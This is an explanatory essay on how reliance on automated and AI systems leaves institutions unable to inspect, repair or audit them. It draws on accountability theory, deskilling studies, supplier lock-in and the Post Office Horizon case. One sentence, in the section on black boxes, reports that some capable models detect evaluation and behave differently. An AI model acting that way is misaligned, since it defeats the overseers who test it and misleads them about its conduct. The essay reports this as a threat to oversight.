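# How dependence on AI systems can leave people unable to inspect, repair or audit them

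## What accountability requires of an automated system

Government agencies, courts, hospitals and banks use automated systems to score people, sort cases and make decisions. Some of these systems follow rules written by programmers, while others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data. An institution that relies on such a system can lose the ability to check it. Its staff may forget how to do the work themselves, the vendor may keep the records and code, the system's builders may no longer see how it is working, and qualified outsiders may be unable to get access to examine it. When the system then makes a mistake, the person affected may find that nobody can explain what happened or correct it.

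Whether that amounts to a failure of accountability depends on what the word means, and people have used it in many senses. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). One scholar he cites would call a public service accountable if it was good, cheap and courteous. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to test. He defines accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, an ombudsman or a journalist.

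Publishing information does not satisfy this definition, since nobody is required to read it or ask about it. Bovens also requires that the actor may face consequences. He argues, against those who thought reporting and debate were enough, that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being answerable from merely providing information. The consequences need not be punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to act, but can expose a fault and leave parliament to press the minister. Some forums can also block or amend the decision, which matters a good deal when a machine makes it.

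Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applied the definition of accountability to AI in the public sector. The actors are still human, and include both the providers who build the system and the public bodies that buy and use it. They must account for how the system reached its output and what the official then did with it.

### Four abilities

A forum can ask a civil servant why she refused an application. When a scoring model produces the refusal, the forum has to rely on records and on people who can interpret them. Bovens had officials in mind and did not spell out what this requires, but four abilities follow from his definition.

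The forum has to be able to see what the system did, which in practice means a log of the inputs, the output, the date and the model version. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping around algorithmic systems, notes that in Bovens's model any kind of record can serve accountability if it helps an actor give its account to a forum.

Access to a system's data is not much use to people who can't understand it. Bovens wants the forum to question the actor and to challenge whether the information is adequate, but a tribunal that receives two hundred unlabelled numbers can't do either.

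Someone must also be able to change the system. Busuioc counts remedial action and redress among the consequences, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) includes the correction of a faulty process. A fine on the agency does not change the model, so if nobody can alter it, the next claimant meets the same fault. This requirement is the most disputable of the four, because Bovens separates accountability from control, which covers every way of directing conduct, and one could class repair as control and leave it out.

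Finally, the forum needs to be able to call in an independent expert, a qualified person who examines the system and works neither for its provider nor for the institution that uses it. Judges and ombudsmen rarely have the training to test a statistical model, and if everyone who has it works for the seller, the forum must rely on the seller's assessment of its own product. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, goes further and makes independent evaluation by the overseer a precondition of all six tests he applies to AI governance, including accountability.

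Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives a similar list: access to evidence, authority to intervene, opportunities to contest a decision, and the capacity to correct the process that produced it. Its example is the American health insurer Cigna, whose physicians reportedly denied claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A doctor was formally responsible for every denial but could not have examined a case in that time. A forum can therefore infer very little from the presence of a human reviewer about whether any of the four abilities exists.

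### Terms, and other names for the problem

An oversight tool is anything people use to watch, test, correct or stop an automated system, such as logs, monitors, test suites and override controls. The supplier is the organisation that provides a system to the institution that uses it. An institution is dependent on a system or supplier if it cannot do its work, or cannot check that work, without it. An agency that can pay benefits by hand in an emergency is still dependent on its supplier if it needs the supplier to find out why a payment stopped.

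A cut-off developer is a person or company that built or maintained a system and can no longer see, test or change it while it is in use. The phrase is descriptive, and there is no body of research under that name.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four "barriers to accountability" in a computerised society: many people contribute to a system, developers dismiss faults as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products without being liable for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits these barriers for machine learning. Busuioc writes of "accountability gaps", and the Stanford post describes an "accountability lag", in which AI multiplies decisions faster than institutions add people who can answer for them. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes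 an "oversight fallacy", in which officials review a system's outputs although its designers settled the important choices long before. These problems differ, but in each of them somebody is formally responsible for a system and lacks the practical means to exercise that responsibility.

### Three conditions that people confuse

The term "black box" covers three kinds of system that people cannot see into: those that nobody can explain, those that somebody could explain but is not allowed to examine, and those that their users have forgotten how to examine. What people can do about a black box depends on which kind it is.

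Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, similarly distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning. Secrecy corresponds to the system nobody is allowed to examine, and the mismatch to the system nobody can explain.

The sentencing tool COMPAS, a proprietary statistical model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a clear case of secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use but, as Rost recounts, required written warnings about its limits and forbade judges to let it determine a sentence. The court could not verify the method because it was a trade secret. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access. The obstacle was a legal claim, which a court or legislature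 could have overridden.

Researchers disagree about how many systems are truly beyond explanation. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the difficulty is often overstated. Even when a model's designers cannot explain its inner workings, an agency can disclose what data went into it, its main design choices, how often it errs and whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. They add that claims of secrecy can protect decision-makers from scrutiny of their own choices, and that regulators should not take such claims at face value. Rost is less hopeful about the most capable models. He notes that some detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, a problem that full access to their internals does not solve. He offers his comparison as a set of hypotheses based on one analyst's ratings. Fraud scores and sentencing tools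 are also far less capable than the models that concern him, so Cofone and Strandburg's argument is more convincing for ordinary administrative systems.

Forgetting is harder to classify. Burrell's category of technical illiteracy comes closest, but it describes a person who lacks knowledge, whereas an institution that has forgotten once had it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) partly fills this gap by arguing that opacity can belong to users as well as the system, so something understandable in principle can be opaque in practice. For example, an agency may own the code, hold every log and have an undisputed right to read both, but employ nobody who can understand them.

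These obstacles need different remedies. Training can help an agency that has lost its skilled staff, but an expert whom a contract keeps out needs a disclosure order. For systems that nobody can explain, Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer simpler models that people can understand. One system can also present more than one of these obstacles, so a claimant who spends two years winning access to the code may then discover that the agency has no one who can read it.

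### An invented case: the benefits agency

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a system that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. The agency suspends payment to anyone who scores above 80. A woman who lives alone scores 86, loses her housing benefit and appeals to a tribunal. Her score is high because the previous tenant never changed his registered address, so the data show two adults in her flat, but nobody knows this yet.

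In Bovens's terms, the agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The claimant's place is less clear. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to this relationship as a third party, while Cooper and colleagues would make people who have been harmed part of the forum. Either way, she may demand an explanation but has none of the oversight tools.

The supplier keeps the log on its own servers and sends the agency only a score and a date. The supplier's engineers can read the log, but the caseworker cannot, and the analyst who wrote the agency's requirements has left. The agency can lift a suspension manually, but only the supplier can correct the model. The contract allows the tribunal to obtain the log, have an engineer explain it, order a correction and appoint an outside expert to check the correction.

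If all of this works, the tribunal learns that the second adult added 31 points. The supplier then changes how the model handles old registrations, the expert reruns the model on her record and a sample of others, and she gets her money back.

Suppose there is no log. The supplier can score her again, but by now the previous tenant has registered elsewhere and the new score is 55. The agency truthfully reports that the system does not flag her. She still cannot show that the March score was wrong, so she has a weak claim to the months of benefit she lost.

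A log that nobody at the tribunal can interpret barely helps her. The false entry appears in it as a 2 in a column with a coded name, among 140 others. She does not know which fact counted against her, so she has to defend her income, savings, travel and household all at once.

Suppose instead that the tribunal understands everything and finds for her, but nobody can change the model, perhaps because the supplier has stopped maintaining it. The agency restores her payment by hand, but in April she scores 86 again. She may need to win the same judgement every month, and it doesn't help claimants with the same fault in their records who never appealed.

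The loss of the independent expert is the easiest to miss, because the case appears to end well. The supplier announces that it has corrected the model, and her score falls. But the supplier may have repaired the rule or only put her name on a list of exceptions, and neither she nor the tribunal could tell which. She has only the supplier's word that the fault will not return with the next update.

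### Why responsibility spreads along a chain of suppliers

The invented agency dealt with one supplier, but Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that real systems increasingly come from several organisations because of how companies now make and sell software. Advanced models require scarce expertise and large amounts of data and computing power, so most organisations rent them. The customer's application sends data to the provider's computers and gets a result back. The provider never hands over the model, and it may itself rent computing capacity or components from someone else.

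This differs from the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people inside an organisation contribute to a decision that no one person seems responsible for it. Bovens describes a workable answer, which is to hold the organisation to account and let it sort out the blame internally. In a supply chain there may be no single organisation to hold to account. Each company controls its own component, and typically none controls the result.

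Each company in an AI supply chain can see only part of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of an actor's view the "accountability horizon". A company knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. A model's provider does not know all the ways customers use it, and the customers usually have no access to the model and often little information about how the provider trained and tested it. Assessing risk requires both kinds of knowledge, and in many cases nobody has both. The chain can also change from one run to the next, since the output of one component may determine which company's service receives the data next.

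In the benefits case, the supplier might buy its address data from a second company, which matches records with a model it rents from a third. If the tribunal summoned the agency, the agency would ask the supplier, which could say only that the address service returned a 2. The fault would lie one step beyond the supplier, with a company that has no contract with the agency.

Making the agency responsible for everything and letting it recover its losses from its suppliers may not be enough. The case for doing so is that the agency chose to buy the system, and Santoro regards procurement as the moment at which a public body delegates its authority. But Cobbe and colleagues argue that European data protection law already tends to treat the customer as the responsible party, although the provider largely determines how the technology works. Providers offer most customers standard terms, disclaim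 liability, and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. A customer may be unable to operate without its provider, while a provider with thousands of customers can do without any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues would rather allocate accountability according to what each company controls, but they offer no procedure for doing so, and their case rests on legal and economic analysis, not measurements.

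Unlike a typical customer, a national benefits agency may be able to refuse the standard terms. Its best chance to negotiate is before it signs, when it can still ask for the log, a right to corrections and the names of the companies further up the supply chain. To ask for these, it needs staff who know they matter, but Cobbe and colleagues warn that organisations that rent their technology may be replacing people who have this knowledge with people who manage licences.

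## How staff lose the skill to check and repair

An agency can dismiss no one and still end up without people who know what to ask a supplier. Before the invented benefits agency bought its fraud score, its caseworkers read every claim. A caseworker who saw two adults registered at a small flat might have remembered a dozen files in which the second adult was a former tenant, and phoned before stopping anyone's money. No manual contained this rule, which she had learned by handling so many ordinary claims.

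With the score in place, caseworkers read only the claims the model flags. They see far fewer files, and rarely an ordinary one to compare with a strange one. Experienced staff become slower and less confident. New recruits learn to use the software but never assess a claim from the beginning, and after some years they are training the next recruits. Staff are left with the work the model does badly, such as a record that contradicts itself or a fault that occurs once in ten thousand cases. This work is harder than what they did before, and they have had less practice for it.

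The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators are mostly left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people poorly suited to both. After about half an hour, people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use, and knowledge that people recall easily only if they recall it often. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing, which an operator who had been running it by hand would already know.

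Bainbridge saw that the damage could stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it themselves, so the plant relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get almost no practice at dealing with failure. She also doubted that people could properly check a computer that had been installed because it made better decisions than they did. She based her argument on psychology and industrial experience, and did not follow operators over time to measure how much skill they lost.

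People who still have their skills can also miss a machine's mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to a medical journal, describes this bias as an acute failure of judgement at the bedside, unlike the slow changes that come from practising a task less. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University, suggests that agreeing with the machine can seem safer because an expert who wrongly overrules it has to defend the decision. A caseworker who lifts a suspension despite a score of 86 takes the same risk.

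An agency can't tell from its records whether a caseworker is choosing to defer to an AI model's score or can no longer judge it, because either way the caseworker approves what the model recommends. One way to find out is to have staff work without the model and see how they perform.

### Endoscopists without the machine

The letter by van de Sande and colleagues responded to a study of the same title by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), which looked at how doctors performed without their AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date.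 Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

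The figures are good evidence that detection fell, but much weaker evidence that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the extra workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits.

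Other numbers in the study support his caution. The detection rate fell by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could be chance, but from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. The centres that started highest also fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, but a busier clinic would lower detection both with and without the AI, whereas lost skill should matter less when the software is helping. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

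A larger study from Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as a substitute for the adenoma rate. That share went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after it among the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven less experienced ones. After adjustment, neither group showed a significant change. The margins of error allow for a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured different things. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and trainees tend to improve over two years anyway,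 which could hide some loss of skill.

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That is reassuring about the doctors, but less so about a hospital that intends to keep its AI. Its staff will remain in the same position as the Polish doctors, and they will have to work unaided the same day the software fails.

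The rest of the medical evidence is thin. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but warn that doctors may have improved over so long a period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Programmers who never learned the task

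Unlike the practising Polish and Norwegian doctors, who already had a skill to lose, a newcomer who starts work with AI already in use may never acquire one. A randomised trial can test this more easily than it can test the slow decay of a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request, and the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

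The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but they plausibly attribute the gap to the AI group getting less practice with errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out each one, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

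A supervisor needs this skill, which is worrying if companies move towards having AI write code and people check it. But the trial lasted about an hour, the programmers earned a flat fee and were told to finish quickly, and none of them needed Trio for a job. Real employees would have more reason to learn it and more time to do so. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools, which do more of the work without being asked, to have a worse effect, which is reasonable, but they did not test it.

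People in the AI group also used the same assistant in different ways. Four handed over all the coding, finished fastest and scored 39%. Another four repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix their errors, and they were the slowest and scored lowest, at 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, corrected their own mistakes and scored 65%. Two let the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the higher scores may partly be due to those programmers being more curious or more capable.

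Telling people not to use AI may not protect their skills either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

### Too few people to check

Staff can also have the skill to check a system but be too few to do it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff. He would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and kept a protected zone between its own systems and the outside. At the same event, Ajay Phogat,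 an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas complained about cutbacks and contract support. He did not say that his colleagues had forgotten how to do their work. Similarly, physicians at the insurer Cigna presumably knew how to assess a claim but reportedly worked too fast to do so.

The difference between a staff shortage and a skill shortage matters when an institution tries to recover. A department that has lost staff can hire or borrow people who know the work, if it gets the money. If a department is fully staffed but its staff have never assessed a claim, hiring more recruits like them only adds people who cannot check the system. A staff shortage can also turn into a skill shortage, because people who leave take their knowledge with them and their overworked colleagues have good reason to pass more routine cases to the system.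 Nobody has measured this at the Agriculture Department, but it follows from how people learn the work.

Rojas's safeguards deal mainly with security. Network monitoring may show that an AI tool has accessed a server it should not, but it will not usually show that the tool has rejected a valid application, because the rejection looks like normal work to anyone who does not understand applications.

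### Does offloading destroy institutional expertise?

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make a much stronger claim than any of these studies. In a draft essay, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts and universities. One of their reasons is that AI systems encourage people to hand over tasks that require wisdom and skill, and people hand over too much because the systems seem accurate. In their account, people's skills then atrophy, and they spend their time repairing the systems' mistakes.

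Hartzog and Silbey treat expertise as both knowledge and what people do with it. A hospital's expertise depends on how its doctors and administrators delegate, defer to one another and judge one another's work. This is a useful addition to Bainbridge, who mostly considered the individual operator. The benefits agency loses expertise when its caseworkers stop discussing odd files with each other, even if each would still pass a test.

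The evidence supports in part the claim that relying on AI erodes staff skills, but it does not support Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI is a death sentence for institutions. Shen and Tamkin found that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it. The Polish study is consistent with a decline among experts, but the Norwegian doctors worked about as well after using AI as before. These studies all measured individuals, over periods from an hour to a few years, and none measured what a whole institution knows. Hartzog and Silbey also say that the damage follows from using AI as its makers designed it. That is hard to reconcile with a trial in which people using the same assistant scored anywhere from 24% to 86%, even allowing for the small number of participants.

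Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose that a bureaucracy use AI only where its staff can verify that the system works correctly. Hartzog and Silbey reply that institutions under pressure to save money or time weaken such rules. The remarks by Rojas support them, because he wanted to drop the human check for lack of resources, not because he had found it useless. But their reply is a prediction about budgets and managers, and it would be wrong about an institution that protected its staff's time.

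### When losing a skill does no harm

Van de Sande and colleagues reply to the Polish study that most people can no longer do long division quickly, yet calculators have not ruined accounting. They call the change "skill reallocation". If software reliably alerts a doctor to polyps, the doctor may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule practice with it switched off.

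They are right that a skill is not worth keeping if nobody needs it to detect or correct the system's errors. An agency whose caseworkers have forgotten how to add up a weekly payment loses little, because anyone can check the sum with another calculator. If they forget that registers often list former tenants, there may be no other tool to catch the resulting errors. Shen and Tamkin drew a similar line when they left code-writing questions out of their quiz, reasoning that a programmer can easily correct faulty syntax with a search or an AI query. They kept the questions on reading code, diagnosing errors and understanding concepts.

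The same job can contain skills of both kinds. Unaided detection of polyps would be obsolete if detection software never failed and found every kind of growth. But Pedersen and colleagues note that inflammatory bowel disease can change the bowel lining in ways that the images used to train their software may not have covered, so a doctor who examines such a patient still has to find any growths herself. The skills that are still needed are also hard to identify in advance, since an institution that knew exactly where its system would fail could ask the supplier to fix it.

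AI can also teach, and some of the evidence for this is strong. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, which is a large effect. It also describes a trial in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor. They did 48% better than students without AI on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without the tutor. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

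In the communication trial, the participants did the work and the AI commented on it. Institutions usually buy AI to do the work itself. The benefits agency wanted a fraud score so that caseworkers would not have to assess every claim, and it would lose part of that saving if it had them assess claims before seeing the score. It could require this only for new recruits or for a sample of cases, but it might still decide to leave the checking to the supplier's engineers. In that case, the caseworkers' loss of skill does no harm as long as the engineers are available, willing to check and honest about what they find.

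## How suppliers come to hold the records, the code and the right to repair

An agency that relies on its supplier's engineers to check the system needs them to be honest, but that is not enough. In the hypothetical benefits case, the supplier holds the log, the model and the power to correct it. A supplier can end up with all three without anyone intending to hide anything.

The supplier usually gets the records because the system runs on its computers, where the logs build up in whatever format suits its software. The agency may own the data under the contract, but in practice it can read only what the supplier's export function produces, which for the benefits agency is a score and a date.

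The supplier normally licenses its software instead of selling it, so the customer may run the program but not read the source code. A machine-learning model's behaviour also depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the code alone isn't enough. To reproduce the claimant's score from March, an expert would also need the weights as they were in March.

A customer who can read a system's code may still lack the right to change it. The contract may forbid changes, or release the supplier from its duty to maintain the software if the customer changes it. Customers often have no copy to change either, because the supplier runs a single version for all of them. Escrow and exit clauses are meant to get around these limits.

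### The one-dollar deals

Switching costs, meaning what a customer spends and gives up when it changes supplier, tend to grow with use. In its first month with the fraud score, the benefits agency could easily go back to reading files. Five years later, its letters, procedures and training are all built around a score, and its past decisions are stored in the supplier's format. A score of 80 from a rival's system will not mean the same thing, so the agency would have to test a new threshold on old cases and perhaps run both systems side by side for some months. The supplier knows how hard it would be for the agency to leave when the contract comes up for renewal, so the agency is in a poor position to insist on better logs.

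The US government may be at the start of this process. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, made deals that gave the whole executive branch access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency, and to Google's Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026, according to the GSA, 3.4 million government users had access to AI through its deals, though they may not all use it.

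Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, argued in a June 2026 commentary for Federal News Network that these prices invite lock-in. He thinks a one-dollar deal might turn, after 30 years, into something like the Microsoft contract that costs the Department of Veterans Affairs $930 million a year. He is arguing by analogy and has no data yet on what agencies will pay when they renew. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, made a similar complaint in protests against the deals. The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether the deals would lock agencies in.

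Garland points out that an agency can own its data and still be unable to use it elsewhere. Agencies can easily move documents and chats between suppliers, but not models that a supplier has fine-tuned (trained further) on the agency's own material, or custom agents that staff have configured with one supplier's tools. The GSA has proposed a contract clause on data ownership, but owning the data would not make these models and agents portable.

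He overstates the technical problem when he says that nobody can move a fine-tuned model at all. An agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose developer lets others download the weights, can run the result on another company's computers. The one-dollar deals generally leave out the programming interfaces that agencies would need to build anything elaborate. Chaillan objected to this because those interfaces would have let an agency send the same request to several suppliers. But without them, agencies probably aren't building much under these deals that would be hard to move. For now, lock-in is more likely to come from staff being used to one product.

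### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented case of a supplier's control over records is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which involves no AI. Horizon is ordinary software that follows rules written by programmers. An engineer with the right records could in principle explain its mistakes, but the people it harmed could not get those records.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system built by ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, used it for everything from stamps to benefit payments. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the difference. A bug that lost or duplicated a transaction could therefore leave a subpostmaster in debt when no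 money was missing.

Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025). The Post Office nevertheless treated Horizon's figures as proof of theft or fraud. It prosecuted people itself in England and Wales until 2013, while public prosecutors relied on the same data in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands liable for losses that did not exist.

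A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall could see little of the evidence. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's main technical ruling in *Bates v Post Office*, established what each party could do. About 555 people, most of them subpostmasters, brought the claim.

| | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read transactions | Own branch only, for 42 days (later 60) | Yes, through its own management systems | Yes, all of them |
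| Read the full record of keys pressed in a branch | No | Only by asking Fujitsu | Yes |
| Insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge | Not applicable | Only from inside the branch | Yes, remotely |
| Find out whether a bug caused a shortfall | Rarely | Only through Fujitsu | Yes |

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* notes that subpostmasters could not record in Horizon that they disagreed with a figure, and had to telephone a helpline instead.

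The record of keystrokes was the best evidence of what had happened in a branch, but the Post Office did not consult it before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied on its management data, which could be wrong. In October 2012 that data indicated that a subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment, and the Post Office charged him for it. He paid, but denied the reversal and hired a forensic accountant, which few people would do over £76. When a Fujitsu engineer finally checked the full record, it showed that the subpostmaster had not reversed anything.

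Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from asking. Fraser did not accept this as an excuse for suspending or dismissing people without looking at the best evidence.

#### The error log

Fujitsu also kept a Known Error Log, which listed Horizon's faults. In 2017 the Post Office, relying on what Fujitsu had told it, told the court that the log was irrelevant and outside its control. Both claims were wrong. Experts on both sides used the log to find many of the bugs they later described in court, and the Post Office's contract gave it a right to the records. Fujitsu had also claimed that it no longer held earlier versions of the entries, but it had about 5,000 of them, which the claimants received only after the trial.

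This makes it hard to treat the Post Office simply as a customer that its supplier had shut out. Fujitsu's control of the records helps explain why the Post Office was badly informed, but not why it asked so few questions. It had the right to see the log and, after 17 years, still did not know what was in it. In an internal paper from January 2017, it complained of a "lack of PO technical competence". It also had reasons not to look. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for a report on an article alleging faults in Horizon, and a colleague told staff to stand down the same day, for reasons that are redacted.

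The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu had also left it with little bargaining power. Minutes of an executive meeting in January 2017 record a warning that negotiations with Fujitsu would be tough because the Post Office did "not hold the power", and that Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow".

#### Remote access

Fujitsu could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts, and could make an inserted transaction look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified to this for the claimants, and Fujitsu's witnesses then accepted that he was right. The Post Office had previously made misleading public statements about this, possibly because Fujitsu had not told it everything Fujitsu's staff could do.

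Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, it recorded only when they signed in and out. Staff used one of the most powerful roles 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but there is little evidence of why. With such poor logs, subpostmasters who suspected that Fujitsu had interfered with their accounts could rarely prove it, and Fujitsu could not show that it hadn't. Fraser did not decide what had caused any particular subpostmaster's shortfall.

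#### The presumption that computers work

English law made it even harder to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement just as Horizon was reaching branches. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence otherwise. For a subpostmaster, the most useful evidence was in Fujitsu's error log. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

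Even people with powerful help could not get a proper check. The Post Office promised a full investigation to the MP of Mrs Stubbs, a subpostmaster. Fraser found, in an earlier judgment that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) has made available, that the investigation seemed to have amounted to Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

#### Second Sight

In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants run by Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson. The firm's interim report of July 2013 found no system-wide fault so far, but disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. It also criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. The Post Office then opened a mediation scheme, and Second Sight began examining about 150 complaints.

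The same month, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office's lawyers did not pass this advice to the board. A closing submission to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) attributed this to the lawyers' failure to grasp its significance rather than deliberate suppression. It was harsher about the response to Second Sight, describing executives who were defensive from the start and refused to consider that Horizon might be to blame.

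Second Sight depended on the Post Office for its fee and documents. Henderson told a committee of MPs in February 2015 that the Post Office was withholding full prosecution files. The next month, the Post Office ended the firm's contract, shortly before its final report on the scheme was due.

#### The judgment and the inquiry

The claimants in *Bates* succeeded where Second Sight had failed because a court could order the Post Office to produce documents. Their expert, Jason Coyne, inspected the error log at Fujitsu's premises in 2018. The log referred to a second set of fault records that the claimants had not known about, and the Post Office later disclosed more than 218,000 of them. The Post Office's own expert eventually accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

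Fraser ruled in December 2019 that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branches throughout the period from 2000 to 2017. He was highly critical of Fujitsu, although it was not a party to the case and had no lawyers there.

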